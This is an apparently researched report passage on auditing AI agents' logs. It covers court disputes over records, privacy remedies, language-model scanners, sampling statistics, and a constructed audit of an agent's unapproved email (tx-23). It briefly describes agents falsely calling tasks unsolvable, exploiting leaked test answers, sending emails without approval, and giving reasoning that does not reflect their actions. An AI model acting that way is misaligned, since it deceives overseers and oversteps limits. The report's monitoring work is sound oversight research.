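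Few developers had promised much of this by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Totals ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. In governance, a policy combining the best commitment from any company on each criterion would have scored 75 per cent, against a median of 20 per cent, so most companies could have improved by adopting commitments their competitors had already made.

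These scores cover written commitments. A company may do more or less than it promises, but the wording still matters. Anthropic's policy at the time provided for an outside review but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under the same limit, the insurance firm's auditor could confirm that Moreau opened each mismatch by noon, but would have no reason to ask whether her verdicts were right.

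Stelling and colleagues also found that phrases such as "may consider" leave companies free to decide later. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, which gives them some reason to keep their promises vague, although what counts as a violation is still unclear.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that much of the talk about auditing is premature, because companies don't make structured, standard claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. This objection is strong for claims about catastrophic risk. It is weaker for a claim that an employee approved an email, because the parties can write the rule for judging that claim before the auditor arrives.

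### Two disputes over records

#### Twenty million conversations

The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. To learn how ChatGPT uses their work, they asked for a sample of 20 million user conversations, from which OpenAI would remove identifying details. OpenAI offered to run a search itself and hand over the conversations that involved the plaintiffs, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

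Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected the offer and on 7 November 2025 ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that Wang thought even conversations containing none of the plaintiffs' work could be relevant to OpenAI's defence that its use of their articles was fair. Wang found three safeguards sufficient to protect users' privacy: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order governing what the parties may do with the data.

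In its objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that more than 99.99 per cent of the conversations were irrelevant to the claim that ChatGPT's answers copy the plaintiffs' articles, and said the plaintiffs conceded this. That would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations among the 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that Wang declined to reconsider in December. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

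The dispute was largely about who runs the query. If OpenAI had searched for the plaintiffs' names, it would have missed any answer that reproduced an article without naming the newspaper. Without unrelated conversations to compare with the matches, the plaintiffs also couldn't have estimated how common copying was or what else people used ChatGPT for. An auditor who receives only the emails that the insurance firm considers suspicious has the same problem.

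OpenAI's objection still has some merit. Millions of people who aren't part of the lawsuit wrote those conversations, and removing a name doesn't protect someone who described a rare illness and a small town in the same message. The protective order therefore has to provide much of the privacy protection, but it also prevents outsiders from checking what the experts find in the logs.

#### A crash record that Tesla said it didn't have

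In 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, crashed in Florida and killed Naibel Benavides. Her family and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, sued Tesla. Their lawyers needed the data from the car's Autopilot unit, and the company didn't initially produce it.

PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*, which draws on The Washington Post, reports that Autopilot units routinely uploaded their crash data to Tesla's servers and then marked the copy in the car for deletion. The plaintiffs' side obtained a forensic copy of the unit's memory, an exact duplicate that includes material marked for deletion. A hacker known as greentheonly examined it and within minutes found the missing data, along with the "collision snapshot" that the car had sent to Tesla. Tesla then admitted in court that it still had a copy, and its lawyer called the company's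 handling of the data "clumsy".

The Spokesman-Review reports that Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered it to reimburse the plaintiffs for related costs. The jury found Tesla 33 per cent liable and responsible for $243 million in damages. Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million, and in August 2025 it asked for a new trial or a much smaller award (Fortune, 2025).

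Two vehicle-data experts in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) focused on Tesla's failure to keep drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads and on its weak monitoring of drivers. They didn't suggest that the missing record decided the case.

The plaintiffs had a legal right to relevant evidence from the start, but that right didn't get them the data while Tesla said it had none. They needed a second copy and someone outside Tesla who could read it. The insurance firm's access agreement includes a map of where each system sends its records, which helps an auditor find such copies. If the auditor can see that the gateway forwards a copy of each entry to a backup service, the firm can't mistakenly report that the entries are lost.

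### Protecting what the logs contain

Organisations have legitimate reasons to refuse access. The insurance firm's emails contain claimants' medical histories, and the hospital's log refers to people who never agreed to let an auditor read their applications. A log can also reveal how a control works, which would help someone get around it, and it can expose methods that a competitor could copy. Several remedies let a reviewer work despite these concerns, but each has drawbacks.

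| Remedy | What the organisation keeps back | Cost to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer fields | Text of emails, applications and conversations | Can't check rules that depend on the missing fields or notice a problem that nobody asked about |
| Pseudonyms | Names and addresses, with codes in their place | Can't compare people with outside registers, and can't match logs that use different codes |
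| Queries run where the data lies | All raw entries | Has to trust the software and its operator, and can't follow up an odd result |
| Neutral custodian | Everything, except under agreed conditions | Pays in time and fees, and has to establish that the deposit was complete |

Removing fields is the easiest remedy, and the reviewer often loses little if the parties start from the decision rule. The auditor of the approval claim doesn't need to read any emails. But someone has to read the text to check a ban on disclosing medical details, and the firm might let one member of the audit team do so on its premises.

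If the logs use pseudonyms, the gateway and the authorization server must replace each address with the same code, such as p-204 for adviser@example.org. Otherwise, none of the 6,604 emails will match a grant on recipient, and the agent will appear to have broken the rule every time. The codes also hide whether a recipient is outside the firm, so the entries need the category field from the firm's schema. To check a rule about advisers whose contracts have ended, the firm must apply the same codes to its contracts register. If the claims team holds the key that links codes to people, the auditor can't independently confirm that p-204 is who the team says it is.

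#### A query that returns no raw entries

In 2026, Anthropic tested the third remedy with research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, which each studied about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them (*Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”*, 2026).

1. The researchers wrote questions, such as whether the assistant pushed back on the user at any point.
2. Anthropic ran the questions on a public collection of chats so that the researchers could see sample results and revise them.
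3. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final questions.
4. Claude read the real conversations on Anthropic's servers and answered each question. The software tallied fixed answers, grouped open-ended ones into clusters of similar answers and dropped any cluster with too few conversations or accounts.
5. Anthropic's staff read every remaining cluster description, redacted or removed some, and sent the rest to the researchers with brief reasons for each removal.

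Anthropic redacted or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of the clusters it reviewed, which covered 3 to 4.3 per cent of the conversations. In descriptions of misuse, it withheld how users had evaded safeguards but generally kept what they had attempted. It also withdrew all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading descriptions. The researchers could publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic, and Anthropic released the same outputs to the public.

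Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and couldn't. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project whose distinctive wording remained in the cluster's description. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially.

That minimum is the main drawback for someone checking compliance. An auditor needs to find the one unapproved email among thousands, but a single email would never form a cluster. Raising the minimum protects users better but hides more of the rare events. The trial also left out business customers' data, which would contain many of the records of agents at work.

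The summaries can also overstate problems. If Claude is asked to name a problem in each conversation and can't answer "none", it will name one every time, however trivial. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes the worst when describing clusters, partly because its instructions encourage it to describe harmful behaviour clearly. Reviewers can't directly correct either tendency without access to the underlying entries.

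The insurance firm could use the same arrangement with a simpler query. The auditor would write a short program that compares the gateway's deliveries with the grants and returns the number of emails without a matching grant. The firm would run it on its own servers while the auditor watched. An exact count of four would be far more useful than a summary of what the emails were about. The auditor would still have to confirm that the program ran on the real logs, for instance by comparing their newest hashes with checkpoints the firm had handed over earlier. The firm would then need to release the four entries so that the auditor could examine them.

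#### Custodians

A neutral custodian is someone outside the dispute who holds a copy of the log and opens it only under agreed conditions. The insurance firm could deposit its encrypted logs with an escrow company each night and agree to let an auditor see a particular day's entries after a complaint. This would keep the auditor from searching all the firm's logs and the firm from deleting the escrowed copy of entries that support the complaint. The firm might not deposit everything, so the auditor still needs the same evidence that the log is complete.

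A custodian could also help when a company won't let the public see an assessor's evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted reports to boards, executives and in some cases regulators. The OpenAI Foundation committee that will receive Transluce's report already has part of this role, but the Foundation controls OpenAI, the company under assessment. Parliament might have more confidence in a custodian from a public body. That custodian could read METR's full report on Anthropic and tell a parliamentary committee whether the redactions hid anything that weakened the report's conclusions. The committee still wouldn't see the evidence, but it would no longer have to rely on METR and Anthropic alone.

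These arrangements take time to negotiate, and a firm that keeps its logs for only six months could lose the October entries before the auditor signs. The firm should therefore pause deletion of the relevant entries as soon as an auditor, an authority or a complainant asks for a log, and ask anyone else who holds a copy to do the same.

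## Reading logs too large to read in full

A program can check some rules without anyone reading the log. For example, the insurance firm runs a program that compares every delivery with every grant to find emails that have no grant, whether there are six thousand emails or six million. Other rules depend on what an email means. Suppose the firm forbids its claims agent to tell a claimant that a claim will be paid before an employee has approved the payment. "You should see the money by Friday" breaks this rule if nobody has approved the payment, while "we hope to decide by Friday" doesn't. No field in the log records the difference, so someone has to read the emails, and a large log has too much text for people to read.

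The firm can have people read a random sample, or it can run a scanner over the whole log and have people check what the scanner flags. When violations are rare, a sample will probably contain none of them, and most of the scanner's flags will probably be false.

### Seven steps

Dubois and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, divide log analysis into seven steps. They wrote mainly for researchers who test AI models. Their running example is a scanner that looks for cases where an agent refuses to do its task. The table shows this example alongside the firm's payment rule.

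| Step | Refusal scanner | Payment rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | Find out whether the results of a cybersecurity test are valid | Check the claim that no email in October promised an unapproved payment |
| 2. Database | Collect the runs, standardise their fields, remove incomplete runs | Collect every run, including incomplete ones, along with the payment approvals |
| 3. Exploration | Read low-scoring runs and try a keyword search | Read emails of different lengths, dates and claim types |
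| 4. Precise question | Did the agent refuse, openly or by avoiding the task? | Does this email tell the claimant that the firm will pay? |
| 5. Scanner | A language model puts each run into one of four categories | A language model answers the question and quotes the sentence; a program looks up the approval |
| 6. Validation | Compare the scanner's answers with a researcher's labels | Compare them with labels from two people who haven't seen the scanner's answers |
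| 7. Use of the results | Count refusals for each model | Count confirmed violations and estimate how many the search missed |

#### Keeping the incomplete runs

An auditor should change the second step of the example, where Dubois and colleagues kept only runs marked as complete. That makes sense in research, because a run that crashed halfway reveals little about a model's ability, but in an audit the incomplete runs may hold the evidence. An employee may have stopped the agent because it was promising a payment, or the agent may have sent the email just before the harness crashed.

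Suppose 100 of October's 5,000 runs are incomplete, and four of the month's five violations occurred in them. Excluding this 2 per cent of runs would remove 80 per cent of the violations. The firm should keep these runs, record how each one ended, and report any that it couldn't analyse. Dubois and colleagues advise that the decision to exclude logs should depend on the goal of the analysis.

Shortening the entries can do similar damage. Im tested a program that checked an agent's actions before they took effect. To save space, the program gave its language model only the first 800 characters of each message. In one run, a customer wanted to change an order, which was allowed because the order was still pending. The word "pending" came at about character 950 of a database reply, so the model never received it and rejected the agent's request five times. In the simulated shop, 59 per cent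 of tool replies were longer than 800 characters.

The firm should also finish its checks for missing and altered entries before this step, since readers often fail to notice altered records.

#### Why the keyword search failed

Dubois and colleagues began exploring the logs because a model had scored unexpectedly low. In some of the low-scoring runs, they found agents that called a step "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. They then searched all the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals, but reading the runs showed that it had missed some clear ones that contained none of these expressions. Models refused in many different ways, especially across generations.

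A search for "approved" and "pay" would fail in the same way. It would miss "you should see the money by Friday" and flag "we have not approved your claim". Keyword searches work better on text that a program writes, such as "permission denied", because the wording stays the same.

#### From question to scanner

The researchers replaced the keyword search with a language model that read each run and classified it as no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal or critical refusal. They gave the model whole runs because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. For other questions, they recommend splitting long logs into parts, since language models tend to miss things in the middle of a long text. Checking the payment rule requires only one email at a time, together with the claim number.

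Early versions of the scanner sometimes continued the cybersecurity exercise instead of judging it. The prompt therefore has to state that the scanner's job is to grade a finished log, and mark clearly where that log begins and ends. Because scanners sometimes report content that isn't in the log, Dubois and colleagues also advise asking for an explanation before the verdict and for a quote that supports it, which a reviewer can check in seconds.

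The scanner also needs a full definition of what it is looking for. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) tested models that check a coding agent's actions against rules. When the rules spelled out what they covered and excluded, the models detected more violations and usually raised fewer false alarms. All the cases were synthetic, so the size of the gain in real logs is uncertain. The insurance firm would have to decide, for example, whether "your claim looks strong" counts as a promise to pay.

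If the log includes the agent's written reasoning, the firm should give it less weight as evidence than recorded actions and their effects, because the reasoning may not state what drove an action. Anthropic acknowledged this after first relying too heavily on such reasoning.

#### Validation

To validate the scanner, a researcher labelled a set of runs by hand and compared the labels with the scanner's answers. On 400 samples, the scanner scored an F1 of 0.998 at telling refusals from other runs. F1 combines the share of real cases that a scanner finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The scanner also chose correctly among the four categories 99 per cent of the time.

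The comparison revealed a kind of refusal that the definition hadn't covered, in which some models gave up and claimed that the exercise was unsolvable. Dubois and colleagues added this to the definition of indirect refusal and ran the scanner on the validation set again. An auditor should use new labelled cases for that second run, because a scanner adjusted to fit one set of cases will score better on that set than on others.

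The sample needs to include runs that the scanner didn't flag. If people check only flagged runs, they can find false alarms but not missed violations.

### What a random sample can show

Suppose one action in 100,000 breaks a rule, and a reviewer reads 3,000 actions chosen at random. The chance that none of them breaks the rule is

0.99999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97.

The reviewer will therefore find nothing about 97 per cent of the time, although a log of a million such actions would contain about ten violations. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, the reviewer needs a sample of size n for which

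0.99999ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which gives n ≈ 300,000. At three minutes per action, reading that many would take 15,000 hours, or more than nine working years.

The same calculation shows what a reviewer may conclude after finding nothing. If the true rate of violations is p, the chance of n clean entries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n.

If a reviewer reads n randomly chosen entries and finds no violations, then with 95 per cent confidence the violation rate in the whole log is no higher than about 3/n. After 3,000 clean entries, the upper bound is about one in 1,000, so a log of a million entries could still contain 1,000 violations.

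Moreau draws 20 emails at random each day, or about 440 in October. If she finds nothing wrong in any of them, up to 0.7 per cent of the month's 6,600 emails, or about 45, could still break a rule.

This bound assumes that the reader recognises every violation. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, calculate how much the bound changes if the reader misses some. To rule out a violation rate of 5 per cent, a reader who notices every violation needs 59 clean logs, while one who notices half needs 119. If Moreau noticed half the violations, her upper bound for October would double to about 90 emails.

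A clean sample can't prove that every email followed the rule, but it can support a weaker claim, such as the hospital's statement that recruiters review at least 99 per cent of rejections. About 300 randomly chosen rejections, all reviewed, would be enough for 95 per cent confidence. If one of them had not been reviewed, the auditor would need a sample of about 470 with no other exception. The parties should fix the sample size and the permitted number of exceptions beforehand, along with the rest of the decision rule.

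The formula also assumes that entries are independent. If a faulty template made the agent promise payment in 50 emails on one afternoon, those emails represent one failure. Im's 2,160 conversations came from only 90 tasks, each repeated 24 times, so the analysis used the task as the unit when calculating uncertainty. Similarly, an auditor who reads every email from three randomly chosen days has a sample of three days, however many emails they read.

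#### Sampling by risk

A reviewer who knows where violations are likely can do much better. Suppose a million actions include ten violations, and five of those are among the 10,000 emails that the agent sent after a policy check had blocked an earlier version. A random sample of 3,000 from the whole log has about a 3 per cent chance of including any violation. If the reviewer draws all 3,000 from the emails that followed a block, the chance rises to

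1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83 per cent.

Risk-based sampling suits a reviewer who wants to find and fix violations, or to look for a counterexample to a claim about every action. Other sensible places to look include the first days after a new version of the agent is released, unusually large payments, and runs that someone stopped.

But the result applies only to the group sampled. A reviewer who finds no violations in 3,000 risky emails still hasn't examined any of the other 990,000 actions. If the reviewer does find violations, their rate among risky emails will be much higher than in the log as a whole. To estimate the overall rate, the reviewer must also take a random sample of the rest and weight each sampled entry by the number of entries it represents. Each of 3,000 emails drawn from 10,000 represents about 3.3 emails, while each of 1,000 entries drawn from the other 990,000 represents 990.

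### Why most flags can be false

A scanner can read the whole log, so nothing depends on which entries the reviewer happens to draw. Suppose a log has a million entries, and 100 of them break the rule. The scanner detects 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other entries. It then produces:

- 0.90 × 100 = 90 true flags
- 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false flags

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags, or 0.9 per cent, are correct. A reviewer would have to check about 112 flags for each violation found, even though the scanner classifies about 99 per cent of all entries correctly. Harmless entries outnumber violations by almost 10,000 to one, so even a low false alarm rate produces far more false flags than true ones.

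The firm could improve the review by adding a second stage, in which a slower, more capable model checks the 10,089 flagged entries with more context. The table assumes that this model catches 90 per cent of the violations it sees and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless entries. It also assumes that a person then reads the entries the second model flags, notices 90 per cent of the violations among them and correctly dismisses all the harmless ones.

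| After this stage | Violations left | Harmless entries left | Share that are violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| First scanner | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Second scanner | 81 | 500 | 14% |
| Human review | 73 | 0 | 100% |

At ten minutes per entry, the person spends about 97 hours on 581 entries, compared with about 1,680 hours without the second scanner. Anthropic's search for break-ins was structured similarly, and its first stage sent about 2 per cent of 481 million transcripts to the next stage.

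Each extra stage loses some violations, and no later stage can recover them. The first scanner should therefore be tuned to miss as few as possible, even if it raises more false alarms. The second scanner may also do worse than assumed in the table if the models tend to miss the same violations, as two human readers can.

#### Measuring what the scanner misses

The ten violations that the first scanner missed are among 989,911 unflagged entries, a rate of about one in 100,000. A reviewer who checks 3,000 of those entries at random has about a 97 per cent chance of finding none of the violations, and might conclude that the scanner misses nothing.

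The firm can measure the detection rate directly only if it has enough known violations, and Mohl and colleagues suggest about 100. With 100, a scanner whose measured rate is 85 per cent could have a true rate as low as about 78 per cent. If one entry in ten contains a violation, people have to read around 1,000 entries to collect 100 violations. In the example above, the log holds exactly 100 violations, so the firm would have to read all million entries to find them.

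The practical alternative is to add invented violations to a copy of the log. These may be too easy to spot, so a detection rate measured on them is probably too high. To create examples of cheating, Mohl and colleagues gave agents the answers to test tasks, but the agents often did the work anyway and their logs rarely showed clear use of the answers. When the researchers told the agents to reveal that they had the answers, the scanners almost always flagged the runs, but those runs were much less realistic.

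A good validation score can be misleading if the validation set contains a much higher share of violations than the real log. Suppose the firm tests the first scanner on 100 violations and 100 harmless emails. The scanner would correctly flag 90 violations and wrongly flag one harmless email, for an F1 score of 0.94. On the full log, the same scanner has an F1 score below 0.02. The refusal scanner's score of 0.998 also depends on how common refusals were in its validation set.

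The firm should therefore report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, since neither depends directly on how common violations are. The false-alarm rate is easier to measure because harmless emails are plentiful. If none of 30,000 harmless emails were flagged, the 3/n formula would put the false-alarm rate at about one in 10,000 at most.

### How well language models find problems in agents' logs

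Mohl and colleagues built scanners for four kinds of flaw in tests of AI agents, such as letting the agent see the answer, and ran each scanner on two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They developed the scanners on one set of logs and then tested them unchanged on others. People checked a sample of flagged and unflagged logs, and the researchers weighted the results to represent the whole set. The table shows the results for logs in which the agent had access to the answer.

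| Scanner | Violations detected | Harmless logs flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 16% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 5% | 62% |
| Flag if either model flags | 75% | 20% | 37% |
| Flag if their average score, rounded down, is high enough | 39% | 4% | 64% |

Combining the models shifted the balance between missed violations and false alarms but didn't eliminate the trade-off. Results also varied by question. GPT-5.4 detected 93 per cent of tests that an agent could pass by guessing, while Sonnet detected only 17 per cent of failures in the agent's tools.

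Many errors came from missing context. In one set of tests, part of the task was to install missing software, and GPT-5.4 often reported the missing software as a fault. In simulated customer service, it mistook an ordinary reply, telling a customer which order contained a tablet, for a leak of secret information. A scanner for the insurance firm could make a similar mistake if it isn't given the standing rule under which some claims are approved automatically.

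The study may overstate how well the scanners work, because the human checkers could see the scanners' answers, which may have influenced their labels. It may also understate what scanners can do, because the researchers made no special effort to optimise them and newer models may do better.

*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the boundaries set for a task, reports a much better result. Five people labelled 100 runs and all agreed on 68. A language model found all 57 of the unanimous violations and cleared 10 of the 11 runs that everyone considered harmless. Most of its disagreements with the majority were on runs where the people had also disagreed with each other. For 70 of the 74 runs that the majority considered violations, at least three people had independently marked one of the actions that the model cited.

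In a second set of 100 runs, the model found all 36 violations that an expert found. By the 3/n formula, it could still be missing up to about 8 per cent of violations. It correctly cleared 90.5 per cent of the harmless runs, after weighting, but all the runs in this set had already failed an automatic check. If it wrongly flagged 9.5 per cent of a million ordinary entries, it would produce about 95,000 false flags.

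The difference between the two studies probably comes partly from their questions. A reviewer can often settle whether an agent acted outside a stated boundary by pointing to one action, but judging whether a test is flawed depends on knowing what its designer intended, which the log may not show. Missing facts had an even larger effect in the tests by Wu and Gong, where a check that used only visible content was right in 96 per cent of its flags but caught just 40 per cent of violations.

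Consistent answers don't prove that a scanner is accurate either. Im had a small model judge each of the 2,160 customer-service conversations twice, and it gave the same verdict 98 per cent of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's scoring, which compared the final database with the correct result, in only 56 per cent of conversations. The model passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed. Running a scanner twice therefore mainly tests for random variation, and further repeats won't remove a bias towards passing.

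### Checking old logs against new rules

A firm may need to check last year's logs against a rule it wrote this year. Rereading every log for each new rule takes a lot of compute. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) tested a method that uses less. One model reads each log once and writes a factual summary without being given any rules. Another model later checks the summary alone against each new rule.

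For runs with a median length of about 28,000 tokens (words or parts of words), checking eight rules cost about a fifth as much with summaries as with full logs, including the cost of writing the summaries. Summaries were cheaper once at least two rules were checked. They also made checking more accurate on four rules that required combining several facts. In 78 per cent of comparisons, a model reading summaries gave a run that broke a rule a higher suspicion score than one that didn't. The same model reading full logs did so in 71 per cent, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

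A short summary may help because it puts the relevant facts closer together. But the summaries left out evidence in long tool outputs and in the contents of messages, so they would work better for checking a rule about recipients than the rule about promising payments. The firm still has to keep the original logs, because a reviewer needs them to confirm a violation.

### Combining a scanner with a sample

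The three-stage search in the table above detects about 73 per cent of violations. If it confirmed no violations in a log of a million entries, the log would be unlikely to contain three or more, because the chance of missing all three is 0.27³, or 2 per cent. If a random sample of 3,000 entries contained no violations, the log could still contain 1,000.

The search justifies that confidence only for the kinds of violation that someone included in the definition. If the agent starts promising claimants a discount on next year's premium, a scanner that looks for promised payments may miss every case. A person who reads a random sample of whole emails might notice the discounts if they are common. The firm therefore needs this sample as well as the scanner, which can find expected violations that may be too rare to appear in the sample.

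The firm should report the number of entries in the log, how many it excluded and why, how many were flagged at each stage, and how many violations people confirmed. It can also estimate the total number of violations by dividing the confirmed number by the detection rate. With 73 confirmed violations and a detection rate of 73 per cent, the estimate is about 100. If the true rate is only 50 per cent, the estimate rises to 146, so the firm should report a range.

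The firm should keep the scanner's exact instructions, the model version, the labelled examples and every answer, because another auditor may want to repeat the search and the same scanner may give different results later. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, the share of violations that two models detected changed by 2.5 to 3.8 percentage points when identical requests were repeated two weeks later.

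## A worked audit of one claim

Zhao follows one claim about an agent from statement to verdict, using few enough emails for an auditor to check by hand. Zhao constructed the records for teaching, without running an agent. In the example, a firm's document agent is allowed to read the folder for one legal matter, summarise it and email documents. The firm claims that "a person approves every external email".

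### The claim and its records

That statement can be audited once the firm and the auditor have agreed on its policy, scope, records and decision rule. Zhao's version is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address from 1 to 31 March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7.

Under P-7, each such email needs a grant from the firm's authorization server that lists the email's recipient and the hash of its attachment. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues describes two ways to get a grant. Either a person signs in to the authorization server and approves the access, or the agent signs in with its own credentials and no person takes part. A grant obtained the second way doesn't count under P-7.

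The new claim is narrower than the statement because it doesn't cover an email that reveals a client's secrets in its text, with nothing attached. One approval may also cover several documents for the same recipient. Zhao defends such batches because approving every action separately may lead people to trust the agent too readily, while an auditor can still check each document against the approved list.

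| Record | Writer | Who gives it to the auditor | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent log | The agent | The firm, as operator | What the agent sent, and any grant it cited |
| Grant log | Authorization server | The firm's identity team | Who approved what, for which recipient and attachment, and when |
| Delivery log | Mail gateway | The firm's IT department | Which emails left, with a hash that the gateway computed itself |

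The delivery log is the independent record because every external email must pass through the gateway. The agent log has signatures and a hash chain, but nobody outside the firm holds a checkpoint of it.

### Five states of evidence

In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step but lets the agent email any domain. The task involves only one outside lawyer, so the auditor could already recommend a tighter limit. The claim is undecidable because the configuration doesn't show what the agent sent in March.

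State B adds the records of email tx-19, which the agent sent on 4 March.

| Time | Log | Entry for tx-19 |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Grant log | User alvarez approves grant g-5531 for this recipient and hash 9f2c… |
| 10:02:14 | Agent log | The agent sends the email and cites g-5531, with hash 9f2c… |
| 10:02:15 | Delivery log | The gateway delivers it to the same recipient and computes hash 9f2c… |

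The approval came before the email was sent, and the grant was genuine and still valid when the agent used it. The gateway computed its hash from the file it delivered, so the agent can't have obtained approval for one document and sent another. This email therefore met P-7, but the auditor would still have to match every other March delivery to a grant before supporting the claim.

In state C, the auditor examines tx-23, which the agent sent to press@example.net on 6 March. The agent log records a confirmation in the chat window under alvarez's account but cites no grant. The gateway delivered the email, and the gateway's hash of the attachment matches the agent's. The grant log is complete for the period when anyone could have approved a grant for this email, and it contains none. The email therefore violated P-7, which contradicts the claim about March.

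State D concerns tx-31. The agent's entry has neither a grant nor a correlation identifier, and the firm lost the authorization server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. Alvarez or a colleague may have approved the email during that hour, so the finding is undecidable.

*Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (Han, 2026) proves that if some records disappear and the rest stay the same, a settled verdict may become "unknown" but can't turn into its opposite, because losing records only adds possible histories that fit the evidence. If the storage move had also destroyed the grant log for early March, tx-23 would have become undecidable, but the auditor could not have correctly found that it complied.

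In state E, the agent log's signatures and hash chain both pass the auditor's checks. But the log lists three emails with attachments sent to external addresses, while the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The finding is therefore undecidable, even though the grant log has no match for this email.

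The last column below gives the conclusion that a trusting auditor might have drawn from the agent log alone.

| Evidence | Finding | Effect on the claim about March | Likely conclusion from the agent log alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: configuration | No email to judge | Undecidable | None, since the configuration isn't in the log |
| B: tx-19 | Met P-7 | Not enough to support it | Approved, because the agent cites a grant |
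| C: tx-23 | Violated P-7 | Contradicted | Approved, because alvarez clicked |
| D: tx-31 | Undecidable | Would prevent support even without tx-23 | Not approved, because the entry cites no grant |
| E: fourth email | Undecidable | Would prevent support even without tx-23 | None, because the log has no trace of it |

A careful auditor with only the agent log would have answered "undecidable" every time, because the log would look the same whether or not the agent had left out an unapproved email. An auditor who trusted the log would have been right about tx-19 without being able to confirm it, wrong about tx-23, and possibly unfair to the firm over tx-31. That auditor might also have concluded from the valid signatures that there were only three emails.

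A language model might not have done better. When Dai and colleagues had three models answer questions about agents' records, between 4 and 15 per cent of the passages the models quoted weren't in the material. Adding an outside record didn't help the models identify faults more often. The auditor should therefore match the three logs with a program and use a model, if at all, to explain the mismatches.

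### Why tx-23 is enough and the fourth email isn't

The claim covers every email of its kind, so one violation contradicts it. To establish a violation, the auditor needs to show that the agent sent the email and that no valid grant covered it. For tx-23, the agent's entry and the gateway's delivery record establish that the agent sent the email. Showing that no valid grant covered it depends entirely on the grant log being complete.

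An approval can come days before an email, so that log has to go back further than 6 March. If the firm's grants last 30 days, someone could have approved this one on 10 February, and a gap in the log that day would make tx-23 undecidable. The hour missing in state D probably doesn't matter here, because the numbering suggests that tx-31 came later. If the server numbered its entries consecutively, as the service that Shaw tested does, the auditor could find other gaps in the middle of the log by looking for missing numbers, but could not detect entries lost from the end this way.

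The fourth email also has no grant, but the claim covers only emails that the agent sent. The gateway recorded an account that people may share with the agent, so an employee may have sent this email. For tx-23, the evidence against the firm came from the agent's log. If that log had also contained the fourth email, the auditor would probably have found a second violation.

The firm still needs to investigate the fourth email and tx-31, even though tx-23 is enough to settle the verdict. It may have sent one or three unapproved documents outside, and the people whose information was in them may need to know.

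### Changes that would have settled the other emails

Zhao recommends four changes: a correlation identifier on every send, a gateway that records which client sent each email, an outside checkpoint for the agent log, and a check for a valid grant before the gateway delivers anything.

| Change | Effect on tx-31 | Effect on the fourth email |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation identifier on every send | Links the entries, but can't replace the lost grant | Helps only if the agent wrote an entry |
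| Sending client in the gateway's log | None | Shows whether the agent sent it |
| Outside checkpoint of the agent log | None | Can show whether someone removed an entry after the checkpoint |
| Grant check at the gateway, with the result in its log | Leaves a second record of any grant | Blocks the email unless it has a grant |
| Second copy of the grant log | Shows whether anyone approved it | Helps once the sender is known |

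The second copy is an addition to Zhao's list. Zhao proposes the identifier as the remedy for state D, but an identifier alone would have pointed to an entry that no longer existed. A copy of the grant log on another system would have settled tx-31 even without the identifier, because P-7's grants list the recipient and the attachment's hash.

The agent should also have its own account. Kasselman and colleagues require each agent to have exactly one identifier, and the access tokens they describe identify the agent separately from the person it acts for. If the gateway recorded both identities, the auditor could tell an email that the agent sent for alvarez from one that alvarez wrote.

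Checking grants at the gateway is the most valuable change, since it would also have stopped tx-23, but it can complicate counting. When the policy service in Shaw's tests was slow, 65 calls each had two records, one from the client, which had stopped waiting, and one from the service. The firm would need the correlation identifier to match both records to the same email.

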